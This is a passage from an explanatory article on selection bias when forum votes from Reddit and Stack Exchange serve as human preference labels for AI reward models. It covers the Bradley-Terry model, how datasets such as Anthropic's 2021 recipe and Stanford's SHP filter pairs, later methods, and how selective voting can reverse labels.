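# Selection bias when platform votes serve as human preference labels

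## How a vote becomes a preference label, and who is left out

Developers train AI chat systems partly on records of which answers people prefer. Paid workers supply many of these records. Others come from websites where readers vote on each other's posts, such as the discussion site Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Each post or answer has a vote score, usually its upvotes minus its downvotes, and researchers have treated the higher-scoring of two answers as the one people prefer.

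Voting on these sites is voluntary, and people can vote on an answer only after finding the site, coming across the answer and getting permission to vote. If the voters' preferences differ from those of the people the training data should represent, the data have a selection bias. An AI system trained on the data will lean towards the voters' preferences.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually recognise one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a main reason developers collect comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. They collect these comparisons as preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as preferred. Usually a paid worker reads both responses and picks one.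 The label is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, it marks the less wrong one.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to give each response a score, called a reward. Developers then use these rewards to train another model to produce high-reward responses, or to select the one with the highest reward from several it has produced.

The usual link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

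$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of every 100 comparisons. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73, because only the difference counts. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of 2 means that A wins about 88 times in 100.

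Training works in the opposite direction, from labels to rewards. The developer looks for the rewards that make the labels most probable, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. With a difference of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. If 73 percent of the labels on pairs like this one favour A, the average penalty is smallest when the difference is about 1.

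The reward difference therefore records how opinion split among the people who did the labelling, but the formula has no term for who they were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward learned this way can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's preferences into one ranking. The survey adds that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

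### Why researchers turned to votes

Comparisons by paid workers are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and expects a good part of the early batches to be thrown away. The buyer must also write detailed instructions and book workers in fields like mathematics weeks ahead. Many teams that are new to this work use another AI model's judgments instead of human data.

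Votes cost nothing to collect, and years of them were already public, attached to answers that people had written for other people. A high score also combines the approval of many readers, while a paid comparison may reflect only one worker's opinion. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, cited the expense of good human feedback as a reason to train first on large public collections, including Stack Exchange and Reddit. Researchers at Stanford later built a dataset of preference pairs from Reddit scores.

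Using votes saves the expense of hiring labellers, but a voter reacts to one response instead of comparing two, as a paid labeller does. Somebody who upvotes answer A may never have scrolled down to answer B, and the people who voted on B may be largely different. When a researcher labels A as preferred because its score is higher, the researcher is inferring a comparison that perhaps no reader made. Researchers who rely on public vote scores also can't choose the voters or ask them their age, country or expertise, as a company that hires labellers can.

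### From the public to the voter

Survey researchers have long dealt with people missing from their data, and their terms fit votes quite well. The target population is the set of people whose preferences the label is meant to represent. Voters are an opt-in sample, which means that they chose to take part and their chances of taking part are unknown. In a random sample, by contrast, the researcher sets each person's chance of selection beforehand and can adjust for it later.

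Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, adapted this vocabulary to the traces that people leave on online platforms. They note that a researcher who has all of a platform's data may call it a census of that platform. But a complete file of votes is a census only of the votes, because it leaves out everyone who read an answer and did not vote on it.

Suppose someone asks a cycling forum how to remove a seized pedal. One reply is four lines long and assumes that the reader owns a pedal spanner and knows that the left pedal unscrews clockwise. Another takes a page and explains the tools and which way to push. The short reply gets the higher score, so it enters the training data as the preferred answer. Four steps separate the public from that score, and people drop out at each one.

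Most people never use the forum. Survey researchers call this a failure of coverage, and it leads to coverage bias, the error that arises when part of the target population has no chance to take part. The classic example is a telephone survey that misses households without a telephone. Sen and colleagues point out that platforms also have the opposite problem, because some accounts belong to businesses or automated programs and some people have more than one account. These accounts can vote too, although they don't each represent a separate person.

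Votes also depend on exposure. An interviewer puts the same question to everyone in the sample, but a forum shows some answers to more people than others. The explainer *What Is Reddit?* says that posts with high scores go to the top of the page and sink as they age, so the newer of two posts with a score of 8 ranks higher. According to Pew Research Center, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings. A long, careful reply posted a day late may have few votes only because few people saw it. Earlier votes also affect exposure, so the first voters partly determine who gets the chance to vote later.

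The eligibility step excludes people who see the reply but are not allowed to vote on it. Reddit, for example, accepts votes only from logged-in accounts. Reddit's *Q4 2025 Letter to Shareholders* reports an average of 121.4 million daily visitors that quarter, of whom 50.7 million were logged in and 70.7 million were not. About 58 percent of a day's visitors could therefore read but not vote, though some of them surely had accounts and had not logged in. This share may become harder to track, since Reddit planned to stop reporting the two groups separately during 2026.

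Stack Overflow long set a higher bar, requiring 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). Users with 15 to 124 points could therefore upvote an answer but not downvote it, so the upvotes and downvotes in a score came from different groups of people. Users earn points mainly when others upvote what they write. *Vote Early, Vote Often* (Stack Overflow, 2010) describes this as the purpose of the design, since those who consistently provide useful content gain privileges and come to help run the site. This makes good sense for running a community, but it is an odd way to draw a sample because the existing voters choose the new ones. In 2025 the site introduced "free votes" for users who have not yet earned the points, which changed who can vote, but older scores still reflect the older rule.

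In a survey, an ineligible entry is one outside the target population, such as a business number in a list of household telephones. A person who is ineligible to vote on a site, however, may belong to the target population. Excluding that person then affects the label in the same way as a lack of coverage, because the person had no chance to take part.

Nonrespondents are readers who saw the reply and could have voted but didn't. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when they differ from the readers who voted. If readers who prefer the short reply and readers who prefer the long one are equally likely to vote, nonresponse lowers the scores but, chance aside, doesn't change their order. But suppose that experienced cyclists upvote the short reply because it matches what they know, while beginners read the long one and leave to use it without voting. The score then reflects the approval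 of people who did not need the answer.

A survey firm can count refusals because it knows whom it telephoned, but a public file of votes does not list the people who looked and did nothing. Sen and colleagues observe that, in practice, a user who leaves no relevant trace cannot be distinguished from a person who is not on the platform. Although the four steps are distinct in principle, a researcher with only the scores cannot tell at which one a given group went missing.

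Votes also differ from questionnaires in how much each person counts. Reddit allows each user only one vote per post, but across a dataset of many thousands of answers, someone who votes fifty times a day influences far more labels than someone who votes twice a year.

### Three target populations

Whether any of this matters depends on whom the label is supposed to represent. There are at least three possibilities, and people who use vote data do not always say which one they mean.

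The most modest target population is the site's own community. If the aim is to predict which replies the cycling forum will like, people who never visit it are irrelevant, and the coverage problem disappears. Sen and colleagues make the same exception, noting that a platform's users do not generally match the target population unless the platform itself is under study. Nonresponse remains a problem because the target population includes regular members who never vote. The community must also be defined, since it might mean the account holders or everyone who reads the forum.

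Developers are more likely to care about the future users of an AI system. No list of these people exists when the votes come in, and who they are depends on the product. Votes from Stack Overflow may suit a coding assistant for professional programmers fairly well but a general chatbot much less. The third candidate is the public. Taken literally, a developer's claim that a model matches "human preferences" refers to the public or an even wider group.

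The pedal question shows how much the three populations' preferences can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of the forum's members prefer the short reply, as do 45 percent of the people who would put the question to an AI system and 30 percent of the public. If the labels reproduce the members' opinion exactly, a reward model trained on them under the Bradley-Terry formula would score the short reply 0.85 above the long one. That is correct for the forum, but the long reply should score 0.20 higher for the AI system's users and 0.85 higher for the public. Inspecting the labels would reveal no mistake, yet the reply labeled as preferred is the wrong one for two of the three populations. If beginners and experts agreed on the question, the same voters' labels would be right for all three.

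### Who votes, and what a vote measures

So far we have assumed that a vote is a sincere statement of which answer is better, but this can be false even if everybody votes. Survey researchers distinguish errors of representation, which concern who is in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern the gap between what a researcher wants to know and what the recorded response captures. Selection on a voting site is a problem of representation. What a vote means and what influences it are questions of measurement.

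Selection bias is distinct from measurement error. If every member of the target population saw the pedal replies and voted, there would be no selection bias. The scores might still favour a reply because it was funny or because its author was well known on the forum, and any remaining error would be measurement error. If instead the actual voters each weighed both replies carefully and reported honestly which was more helpful, the measurement would be sound, but selection bias would remain because experienced cyclists would still outnumber beginners among them.

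Voters use different rules to decide what earns an upvote. Skeet (2009), in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, described his own voting policy for Stack Overflow and began by supposing that other people's might differ. The meaning of a vote also varies by site. Stack Overflow describes voting as a way to send good content to the top and wrong content to the bottom, while Pew Research Center describes a Reddit vote as a way for users to indicate their opinion of something they have read. A dataset that pools votes from the two sites therefore mixes judgments of correctness with something closer to general approval.

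Paid labels also have measurement problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and that preference data are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable people may differ. But paid workers get instructions on what to judge, and a developer can rewrite those instructions if the results look strange, which is impossible for votes that readers cast ten years ago.

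Reweighting voters so that beginners count for more and experts for less addresses selection, but it does not correct for a vote that somebody cast for a joke. Some influences affect both who votes and how they judge a reply, and the visible vote score is the hardest of these to deal with. A high score moves a reply up the page, which changes who sees it, and may also sway those readers' judgment, an effect known as herding. A researcher who has only the final score cannot tell how much of it came from each effect.

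## What the dataset documents say about their own labels

Turning votes into training data requires deciding which scores to compare and which to discard. The main vote datasets have different published rules for this, in some cases with frank warnings about the results. Each rule removes some questions, answers and voters from the data, which adds further selection beyond what already happens on the website.

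### Anthropic's 2021 recipe

Anthropic used votes in a stage that Askell and colleagues call preference model pre-training. This stage comes after a model has learned to predict ordinary text and before it learns from a small set of specialised comparisons. Anthropic hoped the model would then need fewer of these comparisons.

For Stack Exchange, the researchers calculated a score for every answer. They added 1 to its upvotes, took the logarithm to base 2 and rounded the result to a whole number. They added 1 to this score if the asker had accepted the answer, and they gave answers with a negative vote total a score of −1. Then they picked two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions that had no such pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

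Because of the logarithm, the same lead in upvotes counts for less as the totals grow. Answers with 4 and 5 upvotes score 2 and 3, so they can form a pair. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes both score 4, so they can't, although the second has nearly twice as many votes. If the asker accepted the answer with 11 upvotes, its score would rise to 5 and it would beat the one with 21. The label therefore combines the votes of many readers with one decision by the asker. A beginner who asked about the seized pedal could affect the label by accepting an answer, but a beginner who only read the replies could not.

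For Reddit, the researchers used a simpler rule. They paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and comments by automated accounts, which left 1.1 million training pairs. The rule did not account for when each comment appeared.

They also limited the Reddit data to about 50 subreddits (topic forums) that they believed had the best data. The list includes AskHistorians and personalfinance, but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, where an upvote presumably has little to do with whether a comment helped anyone. A third source consisted of 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, and involved no votes. Stack Exchange supplied about 70 percent of the pairs in the combined data.

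Askell and colleagues then trained the models further on several other tasks, including ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story and making ethical judgments. When this further training used only 500 pairs, pre-training on the combined data clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but did not seem to help smaller models. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

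The gain depended on discarding some of the information in the votes. The researchers got better results by teaching the model separately that A is good and B is bad than by teaching it that A beats B. On average, this raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a detailed ranking learned from one source conflicts with the ranking in the next task, so the model has to unlearn it. To check, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols, trained models on scrambled versions of it and then taught them the original order. When the scrambling was severe enough, the models learned the original order more slowly than models without the first stage of training.

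The Reddit pairs also transferred poorly when the model learned only to tell the better comment from the worse one. They helped consistently once it learned to imitate the better comment as well. The researchers hypothesize that training on comparisons alone teaches a model superficial features, such as length. Votes evidently contain some useful information about the quality of answers, but the experiments give little reason to think that other people would rank the answers in exactly the same order.

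### How Stanford chose its pairs

Anthropic did not publish its Reddit pairs, but Stanford researchers published theirs, first as Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, and then as SHP-2, with 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. According to each dataset's card, a documentation page written by its builders, the label should reflect which of two responses is more helpful.

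Stanford researchers built SHP from subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and readers value helpful replies. The answers also had to have some objective basis and not rest entirely on personal experience, so the researchers included askscience but not AskAmericans. They started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time, because Reddit makes it hard to get posts beyond those. They then used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each one, up to 7,500 posts per subreddit.

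Each post had to be a text post written before 2023, with no later edits, no adult content and a score of at least 10. The researchers dropped comments by moderators, people who had since deleted their accounts and the person who asked the question. Both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2. Reddit comments start with a score of 1, so each needed at least one more upvote than downvotes.

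The rules for the Stack Exchange part of SHP-2 are looser. Stanford required a score of at least 5 for the question and accepted any answer whose score was not zero. It kept answers with negative scores because it believed that Stack Exchange users probably downvote them for being wrong rather than toxic, and that this is useful for a model to learn.

### A contradiction about time

Unlike Anthropic, the Stanford researchers took account of when people posted their comments. An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so a higher score may only reflect exposure. They reason that if a later comment still scores higher, readers probably preferred it, and they draw no conclusion when the earlier comment scores higher.

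The summary of each card gives that explanation, but the list of selection rules further down states the opposite condition. It says that comment A counts as preferred to comment B only if "A was written no later than B". Taken literally, this rule would keep the pairs that the summary rules out, apart from ties in time. The sentence appears in both cards, including the SHP-2 card of 11 January 2024, the latest version in the official repository, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023).

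The data fields show which version the builders meant. Each pair has a seconds_difference field, which the card defines as how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared than the less preferred one, and this number can never be negative.

The card's example from Stack Exchange's site for academics supports this. The question is how to respond when an author asks whether you anonymously reviewed their paper. Answer A has a score of 2 and a timestamp of 1490989560. Answer B has a score of 5 and a timestamp of 1491012608, which is 23,048 seconds (about 6 hours and 24 minutes) later. The label is 0, which means the later answer, B, is preferred, but the written rule would have excluded this pair.

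In the card's other example, from a cooking subreddit, the preferred comment is again the later one, so the written rule is almost certainly a mistake and the pairs follow the summary. Two examples are not enough to prove this for 4.8 million pairs, but users can check it because the files include the timestamps.

The cooking example also shows that the timing rule sometimes achieves little, since the two comments appeared two seconds apart and neither had a real head start. The question was how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. The preferred comment, with a score of 340, suggests an enzyme that breaks down the fruit. The other comment is about raspberry stains on a dress and does not answer the question, yet it has a score of 166, so at least 165 people upvoted it.

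### What the filters leave behind

Requiring the later comment to win removes some false preferences, but it leaves an unusual set of true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 3,000 pairs of replies. Readers prefer the earlier reply in 1,000 of them, the later reply in another 1,000, and have no preference in the rest. The earlier reply always has the advantage of more exposure, so the scores might come out like this:

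| What readers prefer | Earlier reply scores higher (dropped) | Later reply scores higher (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier reply | 900 | 100 |
| Neither | 700 | 300 |
| The later reply | 400 | 600 |

If a researcher kept all 3,000 pairs and trusted the scores, the label would be right for 1,500 of the 2,000 pairs where readers have a preference, or 75 percent. With the timing rule, it is right for 600 of 700, or 86 percent, so the rule makes the labels more accurate, as its designers intended. But it also discards all 900 pairs in which the earlier reply scored higher and readers did prefer it. In the 300 kept pairs where readers had no preference, the label always marks the later reply as better.

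As a result, leaving aside ties in time, the first comment on a post can enter the dataset only as the rejected response, and the last only as the preferred one. Suppose that on the cycling forum the experts' four-line reply usually appears within minutes and the careful page-long one the next day. Such a pair enters the training data only if the long reply wins. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour whatever distinguishes late replies from early ones, such as length or references to earlier comments.

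The other filters narrow the data too. The minimum community size excludes small specialist forums. Because the dataset starts from the highest-scoring posts, voters chose the questions as well as the answers, so a question that interested only the person who asked it has little chance of getting in. Excluding edited posts removes questions that people came back to clarify. Questions from deleted accounts are also excluded, and these accounts may be especially common among people who sought legal or medical advice.

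Because of the minimum comment score, even the rejected response in a Reddit pair had more upvotes than downvotes. The model therefore learns to tell liked replies from better-liked ones and is never trained on replies that readers ignored or voted down. For Stack Exchange, the ban on zero scores removes answers that nobody voted on, but also answers with, say, ten upvotes and ten downvotes, where disagreement among voters would be easiest to see.

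SHP's preference for objective subjects may reduce the damage done by the unusual make-up of its voters, because people from different backgrounds probably agree more about how to fix an engine than about how to live. But the preference isn't strict. The subreddit changemyview, where people argue about each other's opinions, supplied 41,646 pairs, or about 11 percent of the dataset.

The subjects also carry unequal weight. The two cooking subreddits, askculinary and askbaking, supplied a quarter of all the pairs, while asksocialscience supplied fewer than 1 in 100. Posts with many comments also count for more than posts with few. The researchers collected up to 50 comments per Reddit post, enough to form 1,225 pairs. The other rules reduce this number a lot, but a few popular posts can still supply a large share of the labels, so the researchers advise users to limit the number of pairs from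 each post.

### What the builders concede, and how well models predict the votes

Stanford's SHP card warns that users of these subreddits do not represent the broader population and, citing Pew Research Center, that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. The SHP-2 card adds that this is probably true of Stack Exchange as well. Neither card gives figures for individual communities, because none were available for the subreddits, so the cards give dataset users no way to measure or correct the bias.

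The builders also concede that the scores are public and influence later votes, and they cite a well-known experiment on herding. They write that the label may therefore differ from the result of a vote in which people judged each comment independently. The timing rule doesn't prevent this, because a late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can also benefit from its visible score.

The builders also warn that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no evidence. They name askhistorians as an exception, because its moderators are strict and expect citations, but that subreddit supplied only 3,541 pairs, less than 1 percent of the total. They advise against using SHP to make models less harmful, because they deliberately left out the toxic material that such training would need.

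The researchers trained language models on SHP and tested them on posts the models had not seen. FLAN-T5-xl picked the higher-scoring comment in 72 to 73 percent of test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65 to 80 percent. Model size made little difference, as SteamSHP-XL, a released version with 3 billion parameters, reached 72.8 percent and one with 780 million reached 72.0. Both had also trained on helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic.

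These figures measure how well a model predicts the voters' preferences, and they would be just as high even if those preferences were nothing like the public's. The test pairs went through the same filters as the training pairs, so the filters' effects don't show up as errors. The 72 to 73 percent figure covers only examples that fit within the model's input limit, so it underrepresents long questions and replies.

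Models predicted votes poorly when they were trained on one community and tested on an unrelated one. The card's example is a model trained on the cooking forum askculinary and tested on askcarguys, a forum about cars. The model may know nothing about cars, or the two groups of voters may reward different things, such as brevity in one forum and detail in the other. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations, but both suggest caution about treating the votes of 18 communities as a sample of one general human preference.

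The builders found that training on less data sometimes worked better. On askculinary, they trained a model only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other, with no more than five pairs from each post. Its predictions improved for test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5. This makes sense because a narrow lead may be little more than chance. But narrow leads also occur where voters are divided, so the score threshold removes some of the pairs for which it matters most who voted.

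### Votes as one principle among several

Other researchers still use votes but rely on them less. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) proposed several rules, which they call axioms, for deciding which of two answers is better. The first is that an answer with more upvotes is more useful. The others do not compare vote counts directly. For instance, an answer to the question should beat an answer to a different but related question, and an accurate answer should beat a copy to which an AI model has added false claims.

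The researchers at Microsoft took their votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. They included a post only if it had at least one pair of answers in which one had 30 percent more upvotes than the other. They set the required gap between the two answers' rewards to the base-10 logarithm of the vote ratio, so an answer with 100 upvotes should score 1 above an answer with 10, and an answer with 13 should score about 0.11 above the answer with 10.

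Unlike the Stanford researchers, they also checked the votes against the judgments of paid annotators, who compared the most upvoted answer with the worst one on 134 questions and preferred the most upvoted in 79.1 percent of cases. This is good evidence that votes contain a real signal. But these pairs came from opposite ends of the ranking, where agreement should be easiest, and the annotators still disagreed with the voters about one time in five. The annotators worked from written definitions of a good answer, so they may have disagreed because they were different people or because they used different criteria.

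A reward model trained on upvotes alone did much worse on answers written by AI systems. The researchers collected human judgments on pairs of such answers to 500 difficult questions. The upvote model matched the human judgments in 38.3 percent of cases, which is below chance, while a model trained on all the axioms matched them in 66.8 percent. Rosset and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the votes, the different style of AI-written answers and the lack of truly irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. Selection among voters explains at most part of it, because the upvote model was trained only on human writing and then tested on AI writing. Still, a reward model's success at predicting votes on a website is a poor guide to how it will perform on the text it is supposed to judge.

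### Votes as a measure of strength

A simple label treats a lead of one vote like a lead of a thousand. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed a method that uses the size of the lead. If the two responses have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the method estimates the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$\frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The constant $c$ adds $c$ imaginary votes to each side, which keeps the estimate close to one half when there are few real votes. The researchers set it to 1. In one SHP example, someone asks whether other bakers also reduce the sugar in recipes, and the replies have scores of 101, 15, 14 and 9. For 101 against 9, the estimate is 102/112, or 0.91. For 15 against 14, it is 0.52. Standard preference pairs would label both comparisons 1.

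Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.91 corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.3, and a target of 0.52 to a difference of less than 0.1. With a label of 1, no finite difference reaches the target, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart even if the responses differed by only one vote.

Cho and colleagues used SHP to compare their vote-based method with ordinary direct preference optimisation. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training, with the AI model GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On a set of general instructions, LLaMA 7B won 55.4 percent of the time with the vote-based method and 32.7 percent with the ordinary one. For the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the figures were 57.1 and 55.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The vote-based method seems to make training more stable, at least for some models,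 but judgments from an AI model cannot show that the results suit more people.

The formula also makes a strong assumption by treating 101 and 9 as the result of 110 people choosing between two replies. They are net scores, and the two groups of voters may hardly overlap. If ten times as many people saw the first reply and the same share of readers upvoted each one, the scores would be similar and the estimate would still be about 0.9. More votes from the same kind of voter bring the estimate closer to those voters' opinion, not to that of the people who didn't vote.

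Cho and colleagues also suspect that Reddit users often upvote engaging replies that are not very helpful. In one example, someone asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A reply that mostly tells the reader to google "human homunculus" has 21 votes, and one that tries to explain the effect has 9. The formula reduces the label for the first reply from 1 to 0.69, which weakens the preference for the less helpful answer but does not reverse it.

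### Who still trains on votes

Developers still train reward models on votes. The largest recent example is *WorldPM*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange responses, treating the response with more net votes as the preferred one. They also used the result in Alibaba's internal training of AI models and report gains of 4 to 8 percent on the company's in-house tests.

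Before choosing Stack Exchange, they trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, using 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. One test used choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from different AI models. The Stack Exchange version scored 62.8 percent, the Quora version 60.2 and the Reddit version 55.1, not far above chance. The source of the votes clearly matters, although the sites differ in subjects and writing as well as in voters.

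A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 62.9 percent on the same test. The Stanford researchers found weak transfer between subreddits, but they tested whether a model could predict another community's votes. Most of the Alibaba tests required the model to pick out answers that were correct, complete or generally better. The two results may be compatible, because a model could learn to spot a bad argument from mathematicians' votes without learning what car enthusiasts like to read.

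The results of adding more data support this reading. As the number of pairs grew, the models became steadily better at detecting answers with deliberate errors, and the larger models improved on questions with a known correct answer. On tests of subjective preference, more votes brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference over style, since some of the judges in those tests favour features such as length, while their models became more neutral about style as they grew. The judges' preferences may also differ from those of Stack Exchange voters, in which case more votes from the same voters would not help.

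WorldPM (World Preference Modeling) describes its goal as a unified representation of human preferences, but its 15 million pairs come from a single network of sites. The researchers chose that network because its pairs gave the best test results. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but it doesn't show whose preferences the data represent.

SHP also remains in use, mostly in experiments on new training methods. *Pref-CTRL* (April 2026), for example, tests a way to steer a model by editing its internal representations. Two other 2026 papers, *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* and *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, divide 600 SHP pairs among five simulated participants that train together without pooling their data. At this scale, the votes are convenient test material, and nobody is likely to use the resulting models.

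These papers describe the same label in different ways. The paper on personalised training gives the same timing rule as the SHP summary, that the preferred comment was posted later, and notes that the labels come from votes rather than designated annotators. The paper on distributed training and *Pref-CTRL* mention only that the preferred comment has the higher score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes one response in each pair as "annotated as more helpful by Reddit users", but the users only voted on comments, and the Stanford researchers inferred the comparison from the scores.

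Reddit votes can also influence both the training and the evaluation of a model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training pairs from four SHP subreddits, including askbaking and askphilosophy, and then scores the trained model's answers with SteamSHP, a reward model trained on SHP. If the voters in those subreddits have unusual preferences, a model that adopts them will score higher for doing so.

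Some researchers now use the text on these websites and ignore the votes. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, have an AI model turn user-written text into a question that the text could answer. The model then writes several answers, and a reward model scores them using the original text as a reference. This removes the voters, but the people who write long posts are also self-selected.

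## Theory: how selective voting distorts a label

Stanford's timing rule deals with one way that the less popular of two answers can get the higher score. The less popular answer can still score higher when both appear at the same time and have equally many readers, because readers who like one answer may be more likely to vote than readers who like the other.

### A pair with the wrong winner

Leaving downvotes aside for now, the expected number of upvotes for a response is

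$$\text{upvotes} = \text{readers} \times \text{share who approve} \times \text{voting propensity}$$

where the voting propensity is the probability that a reader who approves of the response votes for it.

Suppose that 1,000 people read response A and another 1,000 read response B. Sixty percent of A's readers approve of it, and 2 percent of those who approve upvote it, which gives A 12 upvotes. Fifty percent of B's readers approve of it, but 4 percent of those who approve upvote it, which gives B 20. A researcher who compares upvotes would label B as preferred, although more readers approve of A.

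A's approval share is 1.2 times B's, so B comes out ahead once its supporters are more than 1.2 times as likely to vote as A's, even if they are not twice as likely. If 80 percent of readers approved of A and 20 percent of B, B's supporters would have to be more than four times as likely to vote. Selective voting is therefore most likely to reverse a label when opinion is close.

These totals are averages, and with so few votes chance also matters, so B will outscore A about nine times in ten. If 10,000 people read each response, the expected totals rise to 120 and 200, and B wins practically every time. A larger audience therefore makes the wrong label more likely. Taking account of the size of the lead, as Cho and colleagues do, doesn't help, because their formula puts the probability that a person prefers B at 0.62 for both audience sizes.

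Upvotes are not comparisons, of course, but even as a ranking by approval, the scores are the wrong way round.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply much the same model to chatbot feedback, such as copying or liking a response. They treat each signal as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user approves and whether the user acts, so it appears only if both are yes. In their example of unequal propensities to act, people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. A missing signal is ambiguous because the user may have disapproved or may have approved without acting.

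From upvotes alone, a developer can observe only the product of the approval rate and the propensity of approving readers to vote. If 1.2 percent of readers upvote a response, perhaps 60 percent approve of it and 2 percent of those vote, or 30 percent approve and 4 percent of those vote. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on labels with this ambiguity. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a response and choose a "Love" reaction, and the researchers labelled the response 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't. They found a bias against safety in this model and relied on a separate safety reward to control it. Nobody can tell from the labels whether users approved of unsafe responses more often or just reacted to them more readily.

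Wang and colleagues took three datasets with ratings for every response and simulated users who approve of responses but often don't act. On one dataset, they compared their own method with a model that treats silence as disapproval, using R², a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the true ratings. The simpler model's R² was about 0.65 lower than their method's when 10 percent of approving users acted, and 0.10 lower when 90 percent did. The voters in the example above act 2 to 4 percent of the time. The simulation shows that ignoring propensity can make predictions much less accurate, but the researchers chose how the simulated users behaved, and their method is provably unbiased only if its estimates of who stayed silent and why are correct.

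### Exposure and downvotes

Unequal exposure can reverse the ranking even when approving readers are equally likely to vote on either response. If 2 percent of them vote, but A appears late and only 500 people see it, A gets 6 upvotes and B gets 10.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to remove this effect from votes on Reddit and Hacker News, a site where readers vote on technology news. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the relative number of votes it would get if the site showed every article, without bias, to the same number of users, and estimated this from the way votes arrived over time. Popularity reflected quality more closely than expected. This is reassuring about exposure, but the definition doesn't correct for differences in propensity. In the original example, both responses already had 1,000 readers, so B would also be better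 by Stoddard's definition.

Downvotes come from readers who disapprove of a response, and these readers vote at their own rates. Suppose that everyone who doesn't approve of a response disapproves of it, and that 1 percent of these readers downvote. A then loses 4 points and B loses 5, so B still wins, 15 to 8. If the downvote rate is instead 3 percent for B and still 1 percent for A, B loses 15 points and A wins, 8 to 5. The label is then correct, but only because the error from downvotes happens to offset the error from upvotes.

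Subtracting downvotes doesn't remove the effect of audience size either. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings, a net score of 200, with one that has 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative, a net score of 1,000. The second item ranks higher, although only 55 percent of its ratings are positive, compared with 60 percent for the first. Ranking by the share of positive votes would fix this example but not the earlier one. If 1 percent of disapproving readers downvote, 12 of A's 16 votes are positive (75 percent), compared with 20 of B's 25 (80 percent), so B still ranks higher.

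### Why votes are missing

Whether a researcher can correct for readers who don't vote depends on why they don't. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies a classification by the statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin to website ratings. Its three classes fit votes just as well if we treat nonvoters' opinions as the missing data.

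Data are missing completely at random if the chance that an opinion is missing does not depend on anyone's opinion. A forum would produce such data if it showed the voting buttons to one in fifty readers, chosen at random, and all of those readers voted honestly. There would be few votes, but they would need no correction for selection bias.

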